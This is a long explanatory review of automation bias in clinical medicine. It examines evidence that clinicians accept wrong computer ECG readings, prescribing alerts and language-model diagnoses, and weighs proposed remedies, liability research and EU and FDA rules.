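The evidence from ECG reading is indirect. In the Los Angeles hospital records, Chiu and colleagues found that physicians were more likely to change the automated report if the ECG was recorded outside normal working hours. If tired or busy physicians relied more on the software, they might change fewer of these reports. But patients who need an ECG at night may be sicker, with tracings that are harder for the software to interpret, and a physician may not have reviewed the ECG until the next day.

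### Anchoring on the first diagnosis

Researchers have proposed that one reason ECG readers accept wrong diagnoses is anchoring, the tendency to hold on to a first impression despite later evidence against it. A reader who sees "atrial fibrillation" before examining the tracing may look for signs that fit and stop once they find some.

Clinicians can settle on a diagnosis too early even without an automated reading. According to *A computer-human interaction model to improve the diagnostic accuracy and clinical decision-making*, even experts sometimes diagnose impulsively on first impression, and they often miss other abnormalities on the same ECG. A computer's printed diagnosis could replace that first impression. If it named only a conduction fault, for example, a reader might confirm the fault and overlook a heart attack on the same ECG.

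The ECG experiments don't show why readers accept wrong diagnoses. Novotny and colleagues found that wrong diagnoses made the fellows in Brno less accurate, but anchoring on the diagnosis, trusting the machine or barely looking at the tracing would each have that effect. Eye tracking could show whether readers stop searching once they have read a diagnosis. Grundgeiger and colleagues used it, but they showed doctors only correct diagnoses.

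Other results suggest that anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The general practitioners in Goddard's study and the dermatologists in Chanda's gave their own answers before they saw any advice. Anchoring would have led them to keep those answers, but they abandoned about a third of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain omission errors in prescribing, because software that misses a problem gives the prescriber no diagnosis or warning to anchor on.

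### The effort of checking

Lyell and Coiera's review offers the broader explanation that people rely more on a machine when its output is harder to check. They screened 890 papers and kept 40, six of them about health care. They then rated each task for verification complexity, roughly how much mental work it takes to check the machine's output. When people doing one task at a time showed automation bias, the output was typically hard to check. This makes sense if people use software partly to save effort, because a clinician who checks every answer saves little or nothing when checking takes as much work as finding the answer.

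An alert about a drug interaction is fairly easy to check because it lists the drugs and the danger, and the prescriber can look up the interaction. Deciding whether the risk matters for a particular patient may take more thought. An automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation is harder to check because the doctor has to search the leads for P waves and judge the rhythm, which largely means reading the ECG again. Some automated diagnoses, such as first-degree heart block, are easier to check.

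It is also much harder to check that no alert is missing than to check an alert that appears. In Lyell's complex scenarios, to be sure the software had missed nothing, a student had to compare eight medicines with nine other facts about the patient (72 comparisons) and with each other (28 pairs). To check an alert, the student only had to look up one drug. This fits the finding that students opened the page for a falsely flagged drug about three times as often as the page for a dangerous drug that the software had missed.

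However, the effort of checking doesn't reliably predict how much harm wrong output does. ECGs are hard to check, yet wrong automated diagnoses lowered readers' accuracy by only 8 or 9 percentage points. False prescribing alerts were easier to check but increased errors by 57 points. The comparison is far from ideal because the ECG readers were qualified doctors and the prescribers were students, and because withholding a drug after a warning can feel like the cautious choice. Still, it shows that an easy check offers little protection if people skip it or do it carelessly.

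The review also compared tasks that differed in many ways besides the effort of checking. Manzey and colleagues varied that effort within a single experiment. Their engineering students checked nearly all the necessary readings when a fault was simple or moderately complex. They checked less when the fault was so complex that they had to adjust the system and watch its response, particularly if their aid could also make the repair. This supports the claim that people check less when checking is harder. It doesn't show that they then accept more wrong diagnoses, because the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked about as many readings as those who rejected it.

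### When outcomes seem to confirm the advice

Clinicians who don't check the software's output might still discover its mistakes by seeing what happens to their patients. Two experiments by Vinas and colleagues, with 223 physicians in all, suggest that they can miss mistakes even then. In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients whose outcomes contradicted the AI's labels. Afterward, they still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". The researchers didn't ask for this rating in the second experiment.

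In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made it hard to see that the labels were wrong. The drug helped, and they gave it to far more of the patients labelled "highly sensitive", so about 19 of those 30 would have recovered, compared with 14 of the other 30. A physician who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the labels were right. To discover the mistake, physicians had to compare the two groups among only the patients who received the drug, or among only those who didn't, and on average just three "highly sensitive" patients went without it.

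Recovery rates can't explain the result of the second experiment, because 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug. But the physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw about 16 of them recover after taking the drug, compared with about 8 of the others. Vinas and colleagues describe a "causal illusion", in which people overestimate a treatment's effect because patients often receive it and often recover. They suggest that automation bias and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs) may also have contributed, but the experiments could not separate these causes.

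In the first experiment, physicians' attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this system was had no detectable effect on how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions. Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, which tested internet users and did not describe the labels as the work of an AI. The labels' influence may therefore not depend on their coming from an AI.

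Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have acted sensibly, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This is a better defence of the physicians' early treatment decisions than of their final judgements about the drug.

Outcomes can also mislead doctors. If a doctor accepts a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and prescribes an anticoagulant, the patient will probably not have a stroke. The treatment then seems to have worked, although the patient never needed it.

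## Does experience protect clinicians, and which machines mislead them most?

Knowledge of the task gives clinicians some protection. Specialists make fewer mistakes than less experienced readers when the software is wrong, but they still do far worse than when it is right. Little evidence supports the reported claim that doctors with more than ten years' experience are the easiest to mislead. People generally watch automation less closely when it is more reliable, but the main ECG and prescribing experiments did not test this. Fluent explanations mislead laypeople more than predictions alone do, but it is unclear whether this is true of doctors.

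### Specialists and less experienced readers

In Brno, the cardiology fellows agreed with wrong diagnoses less often than the other fellows, although that difference could be due to chance. A mammography experiment points the same way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to grade mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggested grades that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The two experiments produced similar patterns of accuracy:

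| Readers | Right output | Wrong output | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brno, cardiology fellows | 84.9% | 41.7% | 43 |
| Brno, other fellows | 86.4% | 27.4% | 59 |
| Mammography, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |
| Mammography, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |

Expertise made almost no difference to scores unless the automated output was wrong, because less skilled readers could score well by agreeing with correct output.

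These gaps include the help from correct suggestions. They also don't show how much of the difference between the groups came from the machine, because inexperienced radiologists would probably have made more mistakes unaided. Suppose that very experienced radiologists would have graded 70% of these mammograms correctly on their own, and inexperienced ones 45%. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered each group's accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The inexperienced radiologists would still have been easier to mislead, since they would have lost more than half of their correct answers, compared with about a third for the very experienced ones. But the harm to patients, measured by extra mistakes, would have been about the same.

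### A trial with AI-trained physicians

The radiologists and the Brno fellows saw short suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of longer advice, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 and later published in *NEJM AI*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output.

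Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model since surpassed by newer ones. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unmodified, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had put deliberate errors in three of the six.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. According to the trial's public registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), answers earned credit for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the best single diagnosis and sensible next steps. A physician could therefore name the right disease and still lose marks for poor reasoning.

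The physicians who received unmodified advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated the difference at 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Press reports have mixed up the two figures. LaPresse, an Italian news agency, reported the fall from 84.9% to 73.3% as 14 points. The effect on the best single diagnosis was somewhat larger, with 90.5% correct in the group given unmodified advice and 76.1% in the group given errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

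These averages appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which neither group's advice contained planted errors. If the whole effect came from the other three, the adjusted loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

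However, the trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so the 14 points measure the difference between getting good advice and getting partly bad advice. In Brno, that difference was several times as large as the harm from bad advice compared with reading alone. The physicians in Pakistan might have scored close to 73% unaided, in which case the planted errors mostly deprived them of help. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats findings from trials without the necessary comparison group as signals that need further testing, and concludes that the evidence does not yet establish how much harm relying on AI causes.

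### Are senior doctors easier to mislead?

The claim about senior doctors comes from two researchers in Rome, Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda, who discussed the trial in a letter to NEJM AI. Ciccozzi told LaPresse that physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. The LaPresse article gives no figures for either group, and the trial's abstract includes no comparison by experience.

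If the researchers did not plan such a comparison before seeing the results, they could have divided the physicians at five, ten or fifteen years of experience, and one of those divisions might have produced a difference by chance. The trial's public entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists no comparison by experience among the outcomes, but it does not show the analysis plan, which could include one.

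With 44 physicians, even a planned comparison by experience would have been weak. The estimate of the overall effect was uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. Splitting each group into equal halves by experience would have doubled that uncertainty, because each half would contain fewer physicians and the comparison would combine the uncertainty of both. Senior physicians would have had to lose at least 11 points more than junior ones, for example 20 points against 8, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. An unequal split would have required a larger difference.

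The claim could still be true, because physicians who trained long ago may know less about how language models fail, or may remember less of the textbook knowledge that written cases test. But the more experienced general practitioners in Goddard's study changed fewer of their prescriptions after seeing advice, which suggests the opposite.

Branda also told LaPresse that training in AI sometimes makes doctors more vulnerable by giving them a false sense of competence. The trial can't support that, because every participant had the training.

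### The physicians who held steady

A study of skin diagnosis in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 seems to contradict the trial in Pakistan. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions from images with the help of an AI tool, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. When the tool explained its answer in plain language, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the answer was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the tool was wrong, even if its explanation was convincing.

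The conflict probably has more to do with what each study compared than with the form of the advice. The skin study compared how people performed with and without AI, while the trial in Pakistan compared wrong advice with right advice. Physicians who do no worse with wrong advice than alone will still do much worse than colleagues who received right advice, so both results could come from physicians who behave the same way. The form of the advice is unlikely to explain the conflict, since physicians in both studies could read fluent text from a language model.

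Task difficulty may also have mattered. In the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe explains that laypeople only had to decide whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder task of suggesting which skin diseases an image might show. A physician who would have misidentified a rash without the tool doesn't become less accurate by accepting its wrong answer, so steady accuracy does not prove that the physicians rejected the tool's mistakes.

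The results for dermatology physicians in Chanda's experiment support this explanation. These physicians presumably knew more about skin than primary care physicians do, yet they abandoned about a third of their correct answers when a language model was wrong. They had answered most questions correctly on their own, so they had many correct answers to abandon.

In the skin study, medical students deferred more to the tool's mistakes than physicians did on the same task, according to Columbia DBMI. Both groups saw the same kind of images, so the physicians' greater experience, rather than difficulty, is a plausible reason for the difference. Zewe adds that the people who deferred most were also the least accurate without help. It makes sense for someone who is usually wrong to follow a tool that is usually right, but this means the people who gain most from a good tool are also the most exposed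 to its errors.

"Experience" also means different things in these studies. The skin study compared doctors with students and laypeople, the mammography experiment compared radiologists with one another, and the claim about the trial in Pakistan concerns years in practice. A cardiologist five years out of training has more experience of ECGs than a general practitioner with thirty years in practice who reads a few each month. The best-supported conclusion is that skill at the particular task helps. It is much less certain whether more years in practice help doctors who already have that skill.

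### Does reliable software get less scrutiny?

Research on cockpits and control rooms has repeatedly found that people monitor automation less closely when it seldom fails, so they are more likely to miss the failures that do occur. In a 1993 flight-simulation experiment, discussed in Parasuraman and Manzey's review, people also missed many more failures of an automatic monitoring system when its reliability stayed the same than when it kept changing.

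This behaviour can be a sensible use of time. If software is wrong half the time, a doctor finds, on average, one mistake for every two outputs checked. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the doctor has to check 100 to find one, and may reasonably decide to do something else instead. But doctors' attention may fall further than the improvement justifies, or fall equally for the common cases the software handles well and the rare ones it handles badly.

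To test this in clinicians, researchers would have to give similar readers machines with different error rates. The main ECG and prescribing experiments each used a single rate. Half of the outputs were wrong in Brno and in Lyell's scenarios with alerts, and three in ten were wrong in Goddard's cases. Comparing results across these experiments would not isolate the effect of the error rate, because the tasks and participants also differed. Tajima's estimate of how reliance changes with accuracy did not come from clinicians.

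These experiments also gave clinicians far more practice at catching mistakes than ordinary work does. A Brno fellow saw 50 wrong diagnoses in one round. In the Swedish primary care study, the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter about once every two months at each health centre. Several doctors would have shared those cases, so a general practitioner could easily go a year without catching this error.

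Doctors can respond only to how reliable a tool seems, which may differ from how reliable it is. Sánchez describes a sepsis prediction model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Routine use had not revealed how unreliable its risk estimates were. Doctors can notice when a prediction contradicts what they see in a patient, but they need the records of many patients to judge a model's overall accuracy.

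Long use of software might also wear away the skill that protects experts. Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy software that marks possible growths on the screen. After doctors began using it routinely, the share of examinations without it in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Doctors who find fewer growths on their own are presumably less likely to notice one that the software misses. The study only compared the periods before and after the change, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could have contributed to the drop.

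A Swedish breast screening trial is more encouraging. It assigned about 106,000 women either to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. If the radiologists had relied too much on reassuring AI output, more cancers should have been found between screening rounds. Sánchez reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because of the software, but its help at least made up for those errors.

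### Fluent reasoning and one-line diagnoses

An ECG printout usually states a diagnosis in a few words, while a language model can add a paragraph of reasons. Branda suggested to LaPresse that doctors follow such answers because they sound confident, and that people mistake fluency for competence. Neither the trial in Pakistan nor Teng's trial of misleading explanations tested this, because neither included a group that received the same wrong diagnoses without the accompanying text.

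The skin study compared different forms of advice. Some participants saw only the tool's prediction and confidence level. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, or an explanation written by a language model. Laypeople deferred most to the written explanations, which also made them more confident in their wrong answers. Zewe reports that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because a general statement gives them nothing specific to doubt.

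Physicians, by contrast, were most accurate with the bare prediction and gained least from the written explanations, though Zewe gives no figures for the difference, and it may be due to chance. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas for less experienced users it may become part of the evidence. On this view, an explanation could help an expert catch a mistake. A cardiologist who reads that the P waves are absent in a particular lead can check that lead and find them, but the label "atrial fibrillation" does not indicate where to look.

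Doctors also ignore a lot of fluent, correct advice. In another trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model scored 92% by itself. If physicians had always accepted its well-written answers, those with access should have scored much closer to that. Some may have asked it too little to get a full answer, so the result is not purely a measure of how persuasive they found it.

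None of this is a direct comparison for ECGs. Chanda's finding about cited sources suggests that text may mislead clinicians most when it appears to offer proof.

### Time pressure and knowledge of the patient

Many accounts of automation bias list time pressure as a cause. This is plausible because a hurried doctor has less time to check the software's output, but Sánchez's points about attention and memory are too general to show that hurried doctors rely more on software. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads, and that people can hold only about four items in working memory, which limits how many possible diagnoses a doctor can weigh in a hurry.

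The experiments provide little direct evidence about time pressure. The Brno fellows and Lyell's students had no time limit, and Goddard recruited too few doctors to test time pressure as planned. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, but the limit was the same for everyone, so its effect is unknown. Lyell and colleagues tested interruptions and found no detectable effect, although their students had plenty of time to recover.

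Hurrying makes people less accurate even without software, so a proper test would need a hurried group that sees no software output. Hurrying could increase or decrease reliance on the software, because a doctor in a rush might copy the printed diagnosis or dismiss an alert without reading it.

Researchers have also observed the effect of knowing the patient more often than they have tested it. Prescribers overrode far more of the genetic alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers when the patient had taken such a drug before, but nobody assigned that information at random, so those patients may have differed in other ways. Knowing the patient can also mislead prescribers, as when some students in Lyell's study overrode correct alerts because the dose was the patient's usual one.

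A doctor who remembers a patient's earlier ECGs may question a new computer reading of atrial fibrillation, while one who knows that the patient is old and has high blood pressure may believe it more readily. In Hillson's experiment and in Southern and Arnsten's, every doctor received a short case history. Without a comparison group that had no history, we can't tell whether it made the doctors more or less resistant to wrong output.

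## What reduces over-reliance?

No experiment has clearly shown that a remedy reduces clinicians' errors when automated output is wrong while preserving the benefit when it is right. In the most promising trial, flagging doubtful advice from a language model raised physicians' scores by 7.6 percentage points, but the abstract gives only overall scores, which don't separate the effects of right and wrong advice. The evidence for showing clinicians several diagnoses, a certainty score or an explanation is weaker. Warnings and training have not been enough by themselves. Independent reading by the same clinician or a specialist is a plausible safeguard, but it takes extra time.

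A remedy for over-reliance has to preserve the benefit of right output, because right output is much more common than wrong output. In Tsai's trial, right diagnoses raised residents' accuracy by 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by 9. If the software was right 90% of the time, a remedy that removed all of the harm would prevent 9 misreadings in every 1,000. But it would cause 9 others if it also made residents more sceptical of right diagnoses, so that these raised accuracy by 14 points instead of 15. The remedy could still be worthwhile if the errors it prevented were more dangerous than the errors it caused, but an experiment has to measure both.

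### Several diagnoses instead of one

In the last round of the Brno experiment, the fellows had to choose from four suggested diagnoses for each ECG. Novotny and colleagues found that, compared with seeing a single wrong diagnosis, the odds of a correct reading were 4.43 times as high with four options and 10.87 times as high with a single right diagnosis. Together with the fellows' accuracy when they saw a right diagnosis, these ratios imply that they were right about 71% to 76% of the time with four options, compared with 43% to 50% unaided.

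The fellows were also more accurate with four options than in the single-diagnosis round overall, where they were right about 60% to 65% of the time. But half of the diagnoses they were shown in that round were wrong. By the same estimates, a machine that printed one diagnosis and was right more than about 73% of the time would have helped them more than the list did.

Novotny and colleagues suggest that showing readers several options weakens anchoring and makes them think more deliberately. They note that the fellows' confidence matched their accuracy most closely when they saw several options. For cardiology fellows, however, the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.23, barely higher than the 0.21 for unaided reading.

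Learning may be a simpler explanation for the higher accuracy, and Novotny and colleagues could not rule it out. The four-option round came last for everyone, so the fellows had already read every ECG twice.

One of the four options was also always right, so the fellows only had to recognise the diagnosis, whereas in the unaided round they had to write one themselves. Suppose a fellow could name the right diagnosis on 45% of the ECGs, and on the rest could rule out two of the four options and had to guess between the other two. This fellow would score 72.5% on average, close to the actual result, without being any better at resisting wrong suggestions.

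The four options given to the fellows always included the right diagnosis, but a real program would sometimes leave it out. The experiment therefore can't show whether a list protects readers when the software is wrong.

### A displayed certainty score

ECG machines print words such as "possible" and "consider" to signal doubt, but the effect of these words on readers is unknown. In *SPICED-ACS*, Knoery, Bond and colleagues tested using a number instead. In a 2019 online survey, 91 doctors, nurses and ambulance staff read 36 ECGs, supposedly from a 45-year-old man with sudden chest pain. They decided whether each ECG showed a STEMI, an emergency type of heart attack. Twelve did, 12 were normal and 12 were borderline.

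Most of the ECGs came with a "certainty index", a percentage that supposedly indicated how certain the computer was that the ECG showed a STEMI. The researchers invented these numbers, which were low (0% to 20%), medium (30% to 60%) or high (80% to 100%). The remaining ECGs had no index and served as controls.

Knoery and colleagues report that the index improved accuracy, with an odds ratio of 1.063 (p = 0.004). But by their own counts, participants were right less often with an index (1,868 of 2,535 readings, or 74%) than without one (574 of 727, or 79%). A standard test on these counts also gives a p-value of 0.004, so the paper probably reports a fall in accuracy as a rise.

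The results for each level of the index are consistent with the counts. Compared with no index, the odds of a correct reading were 1.15 times as high with a low index, 0.79 times as high with a medium one and 0.49 times as high with a high one. These ratios correspond to accuracies of about 81%, 75% and 65%. Only the difference between a high index and no index was statistically significant.

The index may not have caused that drop. Judging by the number of readings at each level, eight ECGs had no index, nine had a low one, ten had a medium one and nine had a high one. If every participant saw the same index on a given ECG, as seems likely, each level was tested on different ECGs, and those with a high index may have been harder to read.

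Participants did no better when the index pointed to the right answer than when it pointed to the wrong one (odds ratio 1.03, p = 0.615). If they had relied on it, they should have done clearly better when it was right. Knoery and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored the index and looked only at the ECG. The index also had no detectable effect on participants' confidence.

A real certainty score would be useful only if it tended to be lower when the software was wrong. Knoery and colleagues cite a flight-simulator experiment in which pilots who saw an aid's changing confidence were better at avoiding stalls. Their own study can't show whether ECG readers would benefit similarly, because its certainty scores were invented.

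### Explanations and marked evidence

An explanation might help a reader catch a wrong diagnosis by showing what to check. The Siena experiment tested this with 44 cardiology residents and specialists, who saw the simulated AI's diagnosis, then a written explanation for it, and could then revise their answer. A cardiologist wrote the 20 explanations, eight of which were wrong or not fully relevant to the case.

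In *Painting the black box white* (2022), Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues asked the readers to rate each explanation. The readers rated correct explanations slightly higher than faulty ones and were more likely to change their diagnoses when the explanation was correct, but both differences could be due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because four of the six difficult ECGs had faulty explanations and none of the five simple ones did.

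Readers who rated the explanations more highly changed more of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output (a rank correlation of 0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, though the 0.39 was not statistically significant. Cabitza and colleagues warn of a "white-box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people into an error. Their results fit this but don't demonstrate it, since readers may have rated the explanations highly because they already found the AI useful.

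Software could also mark the relevant parts of a tracing and leave the diagnosis to the reader. In Würzburg, Grundgeiger and colleagues found that physicians were right 56% of the time with the ECG alone, 66% with marked segments and 80% with a written diagnosis. Only the difference between 56% and 80% was statistically significant.

Marking the relevant ECG segments increased the share of viewing time that physicians spent on them from 31% with the ECG alone to 50%, but physicians who looked at these segments for longer were no more accurate. With a written diagnosis, the share was 32%, so physicians did not spend noticeably more of their time on the evidence that could confirm it.

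Many of the physicians said the marks were distracting and hard to ignore. A wrong mark could therefore draw a reader's attention away from the real problem, but the experiment included no wrong marks.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations of wrong AI output. Clinicians read case histories with chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They were right 73% of the time unaided, 61.7% with predictions from a systematically biased AI, and 63.9% when the biased AI also showed an image-based explanation.

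The explanations therefore recovered about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost, and even that could be due to chance. The explanations did not seem to reduce the benefit of good output, since accuracy with the standard AI and its explanations was more than four points above the unaided level. The AI tools in this experiment are now old, but a recent review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations still do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

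### Flagging doubtful advice

An explanation from the same software can repeat its mistake, but other software may be able to catch it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial posted in June 2026, with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

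The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues, which the researchers call a behavioural nudge. The first cue gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, to set realistic expectations. The second showed a rating of the recommendation for that particular case, as a number and a green, amber or red light. The rating was averaged across three language models from different families. Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from then scored the physicians' reasoning.

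The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The interval is wide, so the true improvement could be anywhere from barely useful to large. Physicians saw either both cues or neither, so the trial can't show how much each cue contributed.

The abstract doesn't give separate results for right and wrong recommendations, so the effect on physicians' acceptance of correct advice is unknown. If the cues made no difference in the three cases with correct advice, they must have raised scores by about 15 points in the other three. If they made physicians doubt correct advice, scores fell in those cases and rose by more than 15 points in the others. Such a loss would matter more in practice than in the trial, where only half of the recommendations were correct.

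The rating also depends on the three models detecting the mistake. The errors in this study may have been fairly easy to detect because the researchers had planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models trained on similar text may make the same one, and the physician would then see a reassuring green light beside a wrong answer.

ECG machines could use a similar method by running two programs and flagging the tracings on which they disagree. Smith, Rapin and colleagues compared Veritas with a neural network on 500 ECGs. Veritas misread about 99, and the neural network read about 89 of those correctly. The neural network also misread about 34 that Veritas had read correctly. Flagging disagreements would therefore have marked about 123 of the 500 ECGs, including nine in ten of those Veritas misread.

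The sample included only ECGs on which at least one program had reported atrial fibrillation, so the flag would appear on a much smaller share of all ECGs. The figures don't show whether physicians would read the flagged ECGs more accurately. Physicians might also check unflagged ECGs less carefully, just as prescribers may be less careful when no alert appears.

### Warnings and training

General warnings have failed to prevent automation bias. Skitka's students knew their automated aid could fail, and Lyell's students were told to double-check every alert, but both groups still made many errors when the software was wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored much lower when the advice they received contained errors.

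These studies had no groups without the warnings or training, so either may have prevented some errors. But a general warning doesn't identify which outputs are wrong. A doctor who knows that 5% of automated diagnoses are wrong still has no particular reason to doubt the one they are reading. If the warning makes the doctor more suspicious of every diagnosis, it may also reduce the benefit of the 95% that are correct.

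Training in the task itself is more promising, because a doctor who reads ECGs well can see from the tracing when the automated diagnosis is wrong. Specialists' better performance supports this, but it reflects years of practice, and a short course may not have the same effect.

### Reading before seeing the output

An ECG machine could hide its diagnosis until the reader has entered their own. The reader would then have to examine the tracing and would notice any disagreement with the software.

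Committing to an answer before seeing advice doesn't fully protect clinicians. The general practitioners in Goddard's study and the dermatologists in Chanda's did this but still gave up about a third of their right answers after wrong advice. They might have done worse if they had seen the advice from the start, but neither experiment tested that.

The Siena researchers compared the two orders, and readers were more accurate overall when they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start. Making their own diagnosis first may therefore reduce how much readers benefit from correct output, perhaps because people are reluctant to give up an answer they have already written down. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI diagnosed better than colleagues with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. None of these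 results shows which order leads to fewer errors when the output is wrong.

Reading the ECG before seeing the computer report also takes longer. The doctors in Hillson's study spent about 60 seconds on each ECG without a report and 45 seconds with one. If they had read every ECG unaided first, they would have lost that saving of 25 minutes per 100 ECGs and needed more time to compare their reading with the report. The extra time matters little to a doctor who reads a few ECGs a week, but more to a hospital cardiologist who reads dozens a day.

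Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the software gives its diagnosis only on request. Some physicians in their study said they already read the ECG themselves before considering the written diagnosis. But a busy doctor could request the diagnosis immediately, and a confident doctor who had misread the ECG might never request it.

Prescribing alerts already appear after the prescriber has entered an order. Lyell's students still withdrew safe drugs after false alerts, although they were working from a list of medicines and had not chosen the drugs themselves. To catch problems the software fails to flag, prescribers could check the patient's allergies, illnesses and other drugs before submitting the order, just as clinicians can read an ECG before seeing the automated reading. A prescriber who did this every time would depend much less on the software, but would save little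 effort by using it.

### A second reader

A second check by a specialist could also catch many of the wrong diagnoses that a first reader accepts. In the Swedish study, cardiologists corrected all nine wrong diagnoses that general practitioners sent them. Novotny and colleagues cite recommendations that a physician over-read every automated ECG diagnosis, but the general practitioners had done that and still accepted 36 wrong diagnoses.

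If a cardiologist had checked all 988 automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter in the Swedish data, the region would have needed roughly eight extra readings per working day. At a minute each, that is about 16 hours over the six months. The cardiologist could have found up to 36 errors that the general practitioners had accepted, or about one for every 27 readings.

To also find atrial fibrillation that the software missed, the cardiologist would have to read at least one ECG for each of the 13,011 patients, about 13 times as many.

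The printout can also mislead the second reader. The physicians who reviewed Veritas's diagnoses left 38% of its mistakes about atrial fibrillation uncorrected. A specialist would provide a more independent check by reading the tracing before seeing either the automated diagnosis or the first doctor's opinion.

### Blame for disagreeing with the software

Clinicians may accept wrong output partly because they fear blame if they reject it and turn out to be wrong. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment with 282 mock jurors, which suggests that this fear is reasonable and that reading a scan before seeing the AI's output could reduce it. The jurors read about a 50-year-old patient who had a brain scan in an emergency department. An AI system correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient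 then received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

Half of the jurors read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. Of these 142 jurors, 106 (74.7%) decided that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care to the patient. The others read that the radiologist had also interpreted the scan before seeing the AI's result, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) reached the same verdict. The radiologist's mistake and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

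Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but the counts work out to 41%. It also reports that in earlier work with the same case, jurors were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says that radiologists therefore have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients.

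The experiment measured blame, not accuracy. The radiologist wrongly dismissed correct advice, which is the opposite of automation bias, so the result doesn't show that a first reading prevents errors from wrong advice. It suggests a first reading could make it legally safer for a clinician to reject advice that seems wrong, though real jurors would also hear from lawyers and expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that radiology practices face a trade-off between the extra reading time and the lower risk of liability.

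### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware that they may trust the output too readily. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a recent amendment moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028.

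Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026. The non-binding guidance sets out which software the agency regards as a medical device. The FDA counts software that analyses an ECG waveform as a device. Software that warns of drug interactions or allergies can be exempt if it meets four criteria, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them.

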